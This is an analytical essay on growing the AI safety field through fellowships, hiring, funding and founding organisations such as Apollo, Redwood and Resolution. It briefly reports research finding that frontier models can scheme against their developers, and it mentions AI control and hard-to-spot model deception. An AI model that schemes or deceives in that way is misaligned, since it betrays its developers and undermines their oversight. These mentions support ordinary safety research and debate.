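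Kairos and Constellation argue that the field trains too few generalists, people who run programmes, operations or organisations rather than do research. They count about 20 fellowships for researchers and around seven for everyone else, which are expected to train at least 2,000 research fellows and 300 others this year. But they also estimate that the field now has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. Both groups therefore have roughly one fellow a year for every existing worker, so the smaller number of places for generalists does not show that they are scarcer than researchers.

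Their observations about hiring are better evidence. They report that an advertisement for a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research post often attracts zero to five qualified applicants, even when hundreds apply. They base this on their own hiring, accounts from organisations they know and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They published these observations to announce a residency for generalists, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage of non-research candidates.

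The leader of one small, established research organisation, however, told two interviewers that finding generalists was not among its main problems. It had filled its latest operations post through a personal referral. The interviewers were themselves trying to enter the field as generalists, and they had only seven conversations and one written reply, mostly from organisations doing governance or field-building. Still, the remark suggests that the shortage of generalists is worse for employers who don't already know the right person.

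Many experienced people are trying to get into AI safety. The interviewers who heard of 670 applications for a single post also spoke to 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who averaged about 15 years' experience. One had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side said that questions about values actually measured familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article about the difficulty of getting in, so people whose search was going well are probably underrepresented.

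One hiring manager in the same interviews regularly saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready to advance, which seems inconsistent with a field where five is a good number. The most likely explanation is that employers set different requirements. Kairos and Constellation count only applicants who already know a good deal about AI safety. If an experienced manager can learn enough on the job in a few weeks, the pool is large and employers are overlooking most of it. One organisation hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned what was needed in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. People disagreed about research managers, though. One thought that a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, and another thought seniority mattered more than that background.

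### What job advertisements show

Organisations short of supervisors would be expected to advertise more for senior people than for people early in their careers. Eight AI safety organisations were doing so on 17 June 2026, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), which took 69 open roles directly from their hiring systems. It found that 46% of the roles had an explicitly senior title, such as director, principal, chief of staff or head of a department, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. A role counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience.

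The sample is small. The 6% is four jobs out of 69, and two more would have raised it to 9%. Most of the roles counted as neither senior nor early-career had titles that didn't indicate a level, so some may have been open to junior applicants. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four. AIS Hiring Snapshot counted Anthropic's advertisements separately because most of the company's jobs are not in safety. The share of early-career posts there was nearly the same, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to the eight organisations.

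Counting job advertisements also misses people hired without one. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the count therefore understates how hard it is to start a career, since many senior posts are never advertised. But juniors also get unadvertised jobs, and a hire like Kaufman's, straight from a fellowship to Redwood, may not appear in the count.

A more serious problem is that a count on a single day overrepresents posts that take a long time to fill. Suppose an organisation opens one junior and one senior post every month, and takes one month to fill the junior post and six to fill the senior one. On a typical day it is advertising one junior post and six senior ones, although half of the people it hires are junior. The advertisements are therefore reasonable evidence that senior people are hard to find, as Teichman's account predicts, but weaker evidence about how many juniors these organisations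 hire.

### What a funder can pay for

The most obvious way to expand an organisation is to pay for a senior researcher. How much this adds to the field depends on where the researcher comes from. If she leaves another safety organisation, her juniors there lose a supervisor and the field gains little, unless the new job suits her better. If she comes from a university or another part of the technology industry, the field gains all the junior positions she can supervise, once she has learned the subject.

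Nonprofits also have to compete with AI companies. Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff as early as 2021, as Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris mentions a young trader who thought he could not afford to leave his firm for safety work. Shlegeris says that, in hindsight, safety jobs at AI companies would have paid him more than trading. A nonprofit that wants to hire such people may have to offer much higher salaries, and then raise the pay of its existing staff too.

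Some operational help is easier to buy, because organisations can usually hire accountants, lawyers and human resources staff who know nothing about AI safety. Programme managers and people who look after researchers generally need to know the field. Computing power is even quicker to buy and lets current researchers run more experiments, but it doesn't give new recruits anyone to learn from.

Funders can also pay for trials of job candidates. Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted to watch candidates for longer than the usual three-month fellowship, which they thought too short to show whether someone can work independently. Others wanted four-week trials solely to decide whom to hire, and thought these would let them assess four or five times as many people. Only about three such trials fit into three months, so the rest of the gain would have to come from giving each candidate less attention.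 In either case the funder could pay candidates a salary, which would help those who can't take unpaid time off from another job, but the people assessing them would still have to find the time.

Safe expansion depends on research taste and on managers who know whose recommendations to trust. Both take years to develop, so a funder can't buy them quickly. A junior hired this year may supervise others in three or four years. That delay matters more because the interviewees expect organisations to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

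### Fellowships as trial periods

Defenders of training can answer that fellowships already give employers the long trial they want. Teichman reports that fellowships matter as a source of recruits because they let employers observe someone for months. Redwood hired Kaufman this way. If other good organisations do the same, a donor to MATS is also paying for those organisations' recruitment, and training and expansion are less separate than they seem.

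Some vacancies stay open because nobody can tell which applicants are good. A fellowship can fill such a post by showing that a particular person does the job well. But when an organisation's supervisors are fully occupied, a fellowship does not create more vacancies there. It only helps the organisation make a better choice the next time it has one.

Other employers also don't see much of what a mentor learns about a fellow. If the mentor's team isn't hiring, the fellow has to apply elsewhere with only a finished project and perhaps a reference. Teichman's interviewees wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort and could help fellows whose mentors can't hire them. Mentors might praise everyone, as professors do, so employers would need to know how the same mentor had rated earlier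 fellows.

Research fellowships also do little to test whether someone could be a head of operations. One employer found that applicants with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well by setting priorities and working carefully. Kairos and Constellation designed their residency partly to give generalists the kind of chance to prove themselves that fellowships give researchers. The first residency ran for about three months in summer 2026 and had room for 15 to 30 people, so it can meet only a small part of the demand its organisers describe.

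### Redwood Research, 2021 to 2023

Redwood shows what can go wrong when an organisation has money and eager recruits but too little experience. In October 2021 it had ten staff and wanted to grow into a laboratory that did a lot of alignment work nobody else would do. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Redwood that year was $10 million, although Redwood had almost no research record. By early 2023 Redwood had received about $14 million for its own work and $7 million to run Constellation, then a shared office for several organisations.

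In its first large project, Redwood tried to make a language model reliable enough never to continue a story by describing someone being injured. About six people worked on it at first, then more, and later only four. The team made the model somewhat more resistant to attack, but overstated the results in its first write-up, for which it later apologised. In the podcast, Shlegeris says the project went surprisingly badly and had little influence on later work. He wishes Redwood had started with a project that took a month, so that its beginners' mistakes would have wasted less time.

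In late 2021, believing that this project had gone well, Redwood added a second line of research on interpretability, which involves trying to explain how a model works by examining its internals. It also ran a three-week machine learning bootcamp that December for about 40 people. A year later it brought in another 30 to 50 juniors for a programme called REMIX, to apply its interpretability methods. During a week's break in REMIX, Shlegeris increasingly doubted that this kind of research was worth so much of Redwood's effort. Outside critics who had talked to people involved thought that many of the juniors' projects had suffered from too little mentoring.

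Redwood's research team reached 15 at its largest, not counting interns, and was down to 10 by early 2023. About ten people had left, some in several rounds of layoffs. Nate Thomas, then chief executive, thought Redwood's most important mistake was growing too quickly. He blamed it for much of the strain on inexperienced managers, and thought it had happened partly because Redwood had no clear idea of what research it wanted to produce. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times. He had gone ahead because he feared that waiting for clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute. He expected each person to be better managed now that there were fewer staff.

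Redwood's difficulties closely fit Teichman's account. Redwood had the money well before it had the judgement to direct so many people. Greenblatt attributes many of the interpretability mistakes to the team not yet being very good at research. They had poor instincts about what to try first and when to give up. A larger grant would not have fixed that, and might have made it worse.

But Redwood is only one case, and it was still very young when it expanded. An organisation with experienced managers and a settled research programme could probably absorb the same sum with much less trouble. Some of Redwood's spending was also useful. Shlegeris thinks that many, perhaps most, of the bootcamp's participants now work on AI safety, though he accepts that plenty of them would have done so anyway. Max Nadeau, a teaching assistant at the bootcamp, later interned at Redwood and now makes technical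 grants at Coefficient Giving. After its team had shrunk, Redwood did its research on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers.

### Redwood and MATS compared

Shlegeris has good reason to be unsure whether Redwood or MATS found the better way to increase safety research, because the two did much of the same work. Redwood set out to employ researchers but also trained many people who went elsewhere. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports a 2023 survey in which nine people named Redwood among their four main influences and six named MATS. But seven of those nine named Redwood's bootcamps, so the result is hardly evidence for employing more researchers.

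Costs are also hard to compare. At MATS's current rates, Redwood's $14 million would cover stipends and computing for about 470 fellows, who would together do some 90 years of full-time research. Redwood had 10 or 15 researchers over about two years, which comes to roughly 20 to 30 years of research. But the fellows would be beginners working on ten-week projects, and MATS appears cheaper partly because its rates exclude the pay of mentors, its scarcest resource, which is covered by employers such as Redwood.

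MATS and Redwood also depend on each other. Research organisations provide some of MATS's mentors and employ some of its fellows, and Redwood found Kaufman through MATS. A donor can therefore accept that both have been worth funding and still not know which should get the next million dollars. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's researchers to spend some of their time on training and other capacity-building, and intends to do a good deal of it himself.

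## The case for founding new organisations

A founder who can lead research creates jobs and may also give the field another supervisor. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn made the first full case for funding such people. He had launched Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, four months earlier, and he admits that this biases him.

### Hobbhahn's argument

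Hobbhahn would normally advise people to join an established organisation, learn there and help it grow, but he thought 2023 was an exception. Apollo's hiring round had brought in enough good applicants to staff a handful of new organisations. Apollo had no long track record to attract applicants, so he expected better-known employers to be turning away even stronger people. Independent research on a grant would not have suited most of them, because people with families or established careers rarely accept the risk and many people work better in a team.

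He also thought existing organisations were growing too slowly. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, compared with 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo space programme. Closing that gap by about 2040 would mean growing tenfold every five years. He expected transformative AI sooner and wanted tenfold growth every two years, which he thought would require new organisations. One commenter had preferred to enlarge existing organisations but changed their mind after talking to people who worked there. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, so they don't simply keep hiring.

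The yardsticks are weak, since most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran plants, and alignment may need far fewer researchers than that project needed workers. But the field has grown more slowly than even Hobbhahn's slower path of tenfold growth in five years, which implies about fourfold growth in three. By McAleese's estimates, the whole field grew 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025, and its technical staff only doubled.

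The last step in the argument is that little is lost when a new organisation fails. Most of the people it employs would otherwise not be working on AI safety, and some might be making AI more capable. If the organisation closes, they can apply elsewhere with more experience. Hobbhahn therefore thought the loss would be minimal even if more than half of new organisations failed. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each to try for a year, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a full team.

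This argument is convincing for the rejected applicants but less so for the founder. Someone able to lead five researchers could probably have found a job, and the field loses the work she would have done there. The field loses least from a failed organisation when the founder comes from outside the field, or from a job that made little use of her skills.

Hobbhahn guessed that for every available place there were 2 suitable people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and 20 who could do so within six months if they had decent mentoring. He had no solid method, and combined his impressions of Apollo's applicants, of people turned away by MATS, Redwood's programmes and the AI companies, and of MATS graduates who could not find work. Many people apply to several of these, so he may have counted some candidates more than once. The figure of 20 also assumes mentoring that many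 employers lack, so the useful number is nearer 2 if new organisations can't provide it.

Some of the apparent waste may come from employers and candidates failing to find each other. A machine learning engineer who replied to Hobbhahn had led a team, then spent about a year and a half on independent alignment research while one organisation after another rejected him. He wanted to found his own organisation. He later added that the post had connected him with a good position.

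### The objections he answered

Some people told Hobbhahn that the field lacked good research agendas, meaning sets of questions with enough work for a team, and that organisations would follow once these existed. He replied that people can learn to lead research, and that a new team could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work and would develop its own ideas along the way. Redwood's early years give this some support, since its research on AI control came after two disappointing projects. But Redwood had received about $14 million by then, roughly ten times the maximum Hobbhahn proposed for a team of five. A funder who backs beginners on his terms has to expect many to run out of money before they develop a good agenda.

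He answered the objection that mentors are scarce by saying that every senior researcher was once a junior, and that some juniors already have management experience from other fields. He also thought many capable mentors at large AI companies did little mentoring because their jobs gave them no reason to. All of this is plausible, but a new organisation still has to persuade these potential supervisors to leave secure and often very well-paid work.

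Hobbhahn worried about finding operations staff before he started Apollo, but stopped worrying after he started it. He found that good people wanted to enter the field, and that fiscal sponsors (established charities that host a young project and handle its finances) could do some of the work. This is one founder's experience, and it conflicts with what Kairos and Constellation found when hiring for non-research posts. Twenty teams of five also need more administrators in total than one organisation of a hundred, because each team has to arrange its own payroll, contracts and office unless they share a sponsor.

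Hobbhahn's reply about harm is weaker. Critics feared that new organisations would speed up AI, and he himself mentions that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large early grant. He argued that an organisation with less than about $50 million could not train models close to the frontier, and that funders should choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. But a small company can make AI more capable without training a frontier model, for example by selling data or tools to a company that does. Choosing leaders carefully helps more than the $50 million threshold, though it limits how many organisations a funder can start.

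Others argued that a few people produce most of the value and already have jobs. Hobbhahn answered that nobody can tell in advance who those people are, and that they achieve more with a team around them. MATS's later data support him on the first point, since applications were a poor guide to mentors' ratings. He also pointed out that the opposing argument could justify stopping at 500 researchers, 10,000 or a million. That is true, but the field should still stop hiring when the next researcher is likely to add less value than the supervision she uses up.

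### Why funders held back

Ajeya Cotra, who was then responsible for technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, commented on *There should be more AI safety orgs* that she wanted to spend more, including on new organisations. But she was the only person there whose main job was funding technical research. She had started in November 2022, just as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a major source of AI safety funding. She spent her first months on applicants who had lost that money, and much of her time since on existing grants and referrals. She had not invited open applications because she could not have kept up with them.

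She also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training or doctorate. In Open Philanthropy's experience, new organisations often brought complications that other grants did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. She was very unsure how to handle such grants, and each one took more of her time because there was no settled policy.

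The higher bar is reasonable. If a training grant goes badly, one person has lost some time, but a founder who does badly also leaves employees without jobs and perhaps partners with unfinished work. Cotra did not dispute that good applicants were going to waste. Her reply undermines the claim that little is lost when an attempt fails, because every attempt used hours of the one person able to assess it. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, similarly said that even if its donations doubled, the fund would probably support more independent researchers and its existing grantees before most new organisations.

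Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since become bolder, although grantmakers remain scarce. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes shorter investigations, larger grants and a wish to "bet big from the start" on teams the funder believes in. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously of the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving is much more experienced than the founders Cotra had in mind. The grant shows that a well-known researcher can now raise a great deal of money, but it gives a first-time founder little reason to expect the same.

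### Kidd's case for founders

Ryan Kidd of MATS returned to the argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). In his view, status, pay and access to advisers go mainly to researchers, so people who could have founded organisations do research instead or leave the field. He adds that the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and sceptical, which suits them better to research than to raising money. He wants funders to explicitly invite proposals for new organisations, and careers advisers to treat founding as a standard option. Kidd is a founder himself and describes much of the piece as "hot takes".

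His figures make the case look less urgent than he intends. He hopes the field will become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, and reports that the number of people working in it is growing by 25% a year. At that rate, it would be about six times larger after eight years. Tenfold growth would require 33% a year, which existing employers could conceivably manage with more money. Hundredfold growth would require 78% a year, which seems unlikely without many new employers.

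One critic agreed that many more people should found organisations but thought Kidd gave poor reasons for it. If the aim is simply a bigger field, the critic argued, large employers such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind can absorb plenty of people, though the critic thought this would often do harm. Customers can tell an ordinary company whether its product works, but they can't tell an alignment organisation whether it is reducing the risk from advanced AI. Its founder therefore needs an independent understanding of the problem, which the critic would first want to see in published writing. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on other people, but did not think they had to publish research to do so.

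The critic also expected that encouraging young people to found "AI safety" companies would mostly produce companies that sell training environments, the practice tasks AI companies use to train their models. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within two years. This is a fair response, because a count made before there was much money in the business can't show how many founders will stay out of it afterwards.

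### What the incubators have produced

Several incubators now help founders with some combination of training, introductions and early money. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25 and announced 11 organisations from it. Seldon Labs runs a programme in San Francisco for companies working on AI security, and planned to take five to ten teams in its second batch. Halcyon Futures makes both grants and investments, and Kidd credits it with helping to launch at least seven organisations, including Goodfire and Transluce. Constellation also has an incubator, and BlueDot offers funding or a week of help with starting a project to graduates of its strategy course.

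Nobody appears to have published a count of how many organisations these programmes have started or how many survive. Adding up the programmes' own lists would give too high a total. Halcyon and Seldon both list Lucid Computing as a success, and Luthien went through both Catalyze and Seldon. Two of Catalyze's 11 organisations, one led by Jacques Thibodeau and the other by Ronak Mehta, soon merged into Coordinal Research.

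Catalyze Impact did at least set a target in advance. In its proposal, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, it aimed for at least 30% of its organisations, or four of the 11, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Its report on the pilot highlighted three. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's network of donors, Coordinal $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. The report came too soon after the programme to test the target, but all three were still far from $1 million.

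Participants thought Catalyze had sped up their work as founders by about 11 months on average. If that is right, many of them might have founded something anyway, but Mehta could not imagine Coordinal existing without the programme. Coordinal has since wound down. After computing and contractors, its seed money would have covered two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most about six months, and Mehta parted with two co-founders, one after the other. Coefficient Giving then turned down a budget of $1 million, citing a lack of research experience.

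Small seed grants may keep founders going without giving them a fair chance to succeed. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* aims to provide about $50,000 to $300,000 per organisation. That would pay one researcher a $150,000 salary for four months to two years, with nothing left for computing. At least seven of Catalyze's 11 organisations had a single founder, who would have to do the research, raise the next grant and run the organisation on that money.

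Luthien, which builds tools for applying Redwood's research on AI control, was still operating in 2026. It was becoming a for-profit company, partly because Seldon required it and partly because, Luthien said, grants arrived too slowly. Organisations that can't sell anything can't become for-profit companies. Arkose held introductory calls about AI safety with 311 professionals up to June 2025. It then closed for lack of money after applying to every major funder of such work.

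### Apollo Research

Apollo started in May 2023, after Hobbhahn's time at MATS, with eight people and a fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $2 million, despite Open Philanthropy's caution about new organisations. Apollo received another $335,000 that year through Manifund, which gives individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes Apollo as one of that programme's best results.

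Apollo Research has had more influence on how AI companies test their models than most organisations of its age. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. The next year it worked with OpenAI on ways to reduce such behaviour.

In January 2026 Apollo left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It added a team to build monitoring tools for AI coding agents and raised about $20 million, by Manifund's estimate, from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. If that estimate is roughly right, $2.3 million in early donations helped create an organisation that could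 then attract several times as much from investors. This creates a conflict of interest, because Apollo hopes to sell tools to frontier AI companies while also judging the safety of frontier models. It has reserved a board seat for an independent director who may put its mission first, and plans to reserve a second.

Apollo's website now lists 36 staff, 27 of them in technical posts. The organisation has grown to four and a half times its original size in a little over three years. Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organisations could grow tenfold every four years, a pace that would have taken Apollo to about 50 staff by now. If Apollo could not keep up that pace with good applicants and generous funders, few others will. This supports Hobbhahn's view that the field needs more organisations, but it makes his target of tenfold growth every two years look unrealistic.

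Apollo Research once had more good applicants than places. In a 2026 hiring notice, it said its monitoring work mainly needed more staff, and it did not require a formal background in AI safety. Job advertisements naturally sound eager for applicants, but the change suggests that a surplus of candidates can disappear quickly once an organisation has money and needs engineers.

### Whether founders add supervisors or move them

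Suppose three senior researchers at one organisation each supervise four juniors, and one of them leaves to found a new one. She hires four juniors, but her old employer now has room for only eight. The field still has twelve places for juniors, and it has to run two organisations instead of one. It gains four places only if someone at her old employer was ready to supervise and had been waiting for a team.

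A founder adds more if she was not supervising anyone before. Hobbhahn is one example, since he did not leave a senior post to start Apollo. Others are the people Teichman heard about who could not hire because of headcount rules at their large organisations. A donor can pay such a person to leave and lead a team at a new organisation, which a grant to an existing one can't do.

There may be a fair number of potential supervisors. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, according to Kidd. Some of those it rejected were presumably not good enough. Nobody has published how many could lead a small team, or how many would want to leave their jobs to do it.

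New organisations can also train supervisors, provided they take beginners. Apollo Research does so only in part. According to its *We're hiring*, it offers no internships, but its staff regularly mentor on fellowships. This adds to the supply of mentoring, but the fellows still need another employer if Apollo has no place for them.

Timaeus and Resolution show both sides of the dispute. In 2023 Hobbhahn said he would happily give more than $500,000 to develop the work of Jesse Hoogland, a fairly junior researcher who went on to co-found Timaeus. That August, Timaeus received its first funding, $143,000 through Manifund. Three years later its researchers joined colleagues from the AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution. Manifund values its early stake at $7.6 million. This treats the grant as a purchase of shares and the $160 million as a rise in their price. The calculation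 measures a later funder's confidence, and Manifund chose the example because it had gone well. Still, Timaeus helped junior researchers become people the largest AI safety funder would back.

Resolution began by moving experienced people from existing organisations. The institute's alignment team has to replace those who left, and Timaeus no longer exists as a separate employer. Resolution will increase the amount of supervision available in the field if its money lets the same people guide larger teams, or if it draws senior researchers from outside AI safety. It is recruiting theorists, engineers and operations staff. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring targets and computing needs. If those targets only count the people hired, Resolution could meet them by recruiting from other safety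 organisations.

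## The case that more researchers will not solve alignment

Resolution's hiring targets make sense if an extra alignment researcher usually adds something useful. Several experienced people in the field doubt this, and would still doubt it if every fellow found a job and a good manager.

### Whether newcomers avoid the hard problems

John Wentworth, a researcher who once mentored Kidd at MATS, hoped for years that alignment researchers would settle on shared methods and then progress much faster. He gave up that hope in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), where he compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who has lost his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He tries to explain how this could have happened, but doesn't try to prove that most alignment work is like this, which he says would take hundreds of pages.

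Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Suppose Alice and Bob, two computer science graduates from a middling university, each join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows even when its overseers' sensors mislead them. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He gets small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see his progress, but not whether it matters. If this happens across the field, most of the people who stay will be working on problems that yield quick results. Wentworth accepts that these could be the right problems, but the same people would stay even if they weren't.

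He also thinks many people glimpse a hard problem, see nowhere to start, and turn to a simplified version that they justify afterwards. In his experience, physicists do this less, and progress takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. University effective altruism groups, which he regards as the field's main source of recruits, mostly attract ordinary science and engineering students. He has tried to train people himself and found no substitute for years of technical study. He would rather recruit people who already have that background and let them form a community mostly separate from the current one.

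On this account, doubling the number of fellows, or the staff of an organisation that does Bob's kind of work, mainly produces more Bobs. New organisations may be no better. Jeremy Gillen, replying to Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, thought founders were especially likely to slide from the real problem to an easier one. He also complained that MATS had dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on real problems. Kidd said this referred to two people, and that a committee of experts had informed the decision. Gillen later called his comment low-effort and praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but still didn't accept the committee as an excuse. He has a point, because a committee of established experts will tend to favour the kinds of work the field already does.

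Funders may narrow the field in the same way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for the surge of interest in interpretability. Google DeepMind was already pulling back from some of its interpretability work when the article appeared. People who had trained for that work would have had to change direction.

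Wentworth's critics dispute both his diagnosis and his remedy. One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer also cited a reply by the researcher Leo Gao, who pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. If so, the amount of poor work in alignment is a weak reason to stop growing the field. Wentworth would need to show that poor work prevents good work, for instance by taking its funding or driving Alice out.

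People also disagree about which difficult work is useful. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. Theorists are divided too. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason. One of its early contributors, commenting on *What just happened?*, the first post in a 2026 series by Richard Ngo, loved the subject but saw little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are now building. Ngo replied to another sceptic that physics must also have looked too messy for a simple theory before Newton. That is a reason to pay some people to look for a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't show that they will find one.

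Some of the neglect may be unrelated to recruits' ability. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* blamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), saying that it pioneered agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, which led many people to conclude that nobody else could succeed with that approach.

### Whether a fellowship can teach judgement

The best reply to Wentworth is that people can learn to choose good problems. Kidd says most of the technical mentors his critic Oliver Habryka admires look mainly for research ability and expect fellows to learn taste and strategy on the job. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, was the critic who wanted founders to publish their thinking first. He agrees that people can often learn taste this way but is very wary of recruiting anyone who doesn't care much about human extinction.

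Ngo's own career gives the reply some support. In 2017 he spent a three-month internship with the researcher Owain Evans mostly sitting and thinking, and produced a few blog posts. He believes it nudged him towards thinking more deeply about AI safety, though he finds it hard to say how much. He now looks for MATS fellows who would be happy to spend their time the same way. But at a recent MATS poster session, he noticed that a large majority of the projects looked shallow. He acknowledges that three months is too short for most deep work, and fellows' careers benefit most from results that employers can recognise. This is close to Wentworth's account of Bob. It also suggests that letting some fellows finish without a result would be a cheaper remedy than recruiting physicists. MATS has already reduced the pressure somewhat by accepting 75% of one recent cohort for a six-month extension.

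People disagree about whether MATS fellows are getting better or worse. Habryka thinks the typical fellow has become weaker with each of the last few cohorts, and claims that half of the fellows can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd replies that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements have all improved. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had fallen slightly, although the earlier cohort had more very weak people. The same fellow thought most of the later cohort were very concerned about existential risk.

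Habryka suspects that ratings rose because newer mentors care mainly about machine learning skill, and Kidd largely agrees but considers that a good thing. The two are therefore measuring different abilities. Ratings by the same mentors over several years would show whether fellows had improved by those mentors' standards, but not whether their work was important.

A better test would be to list research directions that people on both sides now value and find out who started each one, how long they had been in the field and how they entered it. Some examples are encouraging. Fellows did the Anthropic experiment with owls and number sequences, and Marius Hobbhahn says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that MATS gave him the time to develop the agenda on which he founded Apollo. But he had interrupted a doctorate in machine learning to attend, so he already had the years of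 technical study that Wentworth asks for. Both examples were also noticed after they had succeeded, and there is no comparable record of fellows who produced nothing new.

A funder who finds Wentworth persuasive should pay particular people for several years without asking for early results, and pay for meetings such as ILIAD, the theory conference he admires. Twenty researchers at $150,000 a year for five years would cost $15 million, about a tenth of what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. A large funder could try this without closing any fellowships. The difficulty is telling an Alice who needs more time from someone who will never make progress.

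Funding fewer people more generously also doesn't settle which work to fund. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is highly selective, but Resolution's leader, Irving, proposed debate, which is Wentworth's example of an easy project. Either Irving or Wentworth has badly misjudged what is hard, and even a careful funder has to side with one of them.

### Whether training supplies the AI companies

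At a 2026 summit for people in the field, one attendee described fellowships as internship programmes for the AI companies. Habryka made a similar complaint in his exchange with Kidd. He described expanding the field as "shoveling talent into" the companies, where he thinks safety researchers are pressured to understate how difficult and dangerous the problem is.

Another commenter, who helped MIRI recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020, described how this can happen. The recruiter's clearest effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, this participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and has stayed in that work since. The recruiter still thinks the workshops probably did more good than harm. But someone who changes another person's career after a few conversations has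 almost no control over what that person does next.

Kidd finds the MATS figures reassuring. He estimates that about 2% of alumni work on capabilities at frontier AI companies and 22% on safety at for-profit companies. MATS's 2025 survey implied a far higher share at frontier companies, so either its respondents were very unusual or one of the figures is wrong. Kidd concedes that the companies MATS alumni join today may later look much worse, as OpenAI did to many people after the MIRI workshops.

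Counting jobs labelled "safety" won't settle the dispute if safety research itself makes AI more powerful. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that it often has. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers concerned about alignment developed it at OpenAI, partly as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. The technique then helped make ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI. At DeepMind, by Ngo's account, Irving's arrival from OpenAI turned scattered interest in language models into a serious effort. Irving helped start the company's first large language model and then led its work on a chatbot trained with human feedback.

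Paul Christiano, who worked on training models with human feedback at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. This is good evidence that human feedback made a better product, but it doesn't show how much later a similar chatbot would have appeared if the safety researchers had refused to help.

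Christiano also argued that holding back would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later, once people realised what the models could do. Ngo objects that safety researchers used this reasoning to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, until hardware was almost the only thing still slowing progress. A commenter on his first post suggested a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, safety researchers may have had no better option, and their record is weaker evidence about their judgement. Ngo objects to giving influence to people who achieve the opposite of what they set out to do, and he no longer finds it defensible to promote the field broadly, though he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

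Defenders of company safety teams reply that these teams have influence outsiders lack, because they can apply a safer training method to the company's next model rather than just publish it. Kidd wants alignment to burden developers as little as possible at every stage, so that they have less reason to skip it. Another participant in his discussion pointed out that current models make so many careless errors and false claims that deliberate deception would be hard to spot among them. Training models to behave more reliably would make real warning signs easier to notice.

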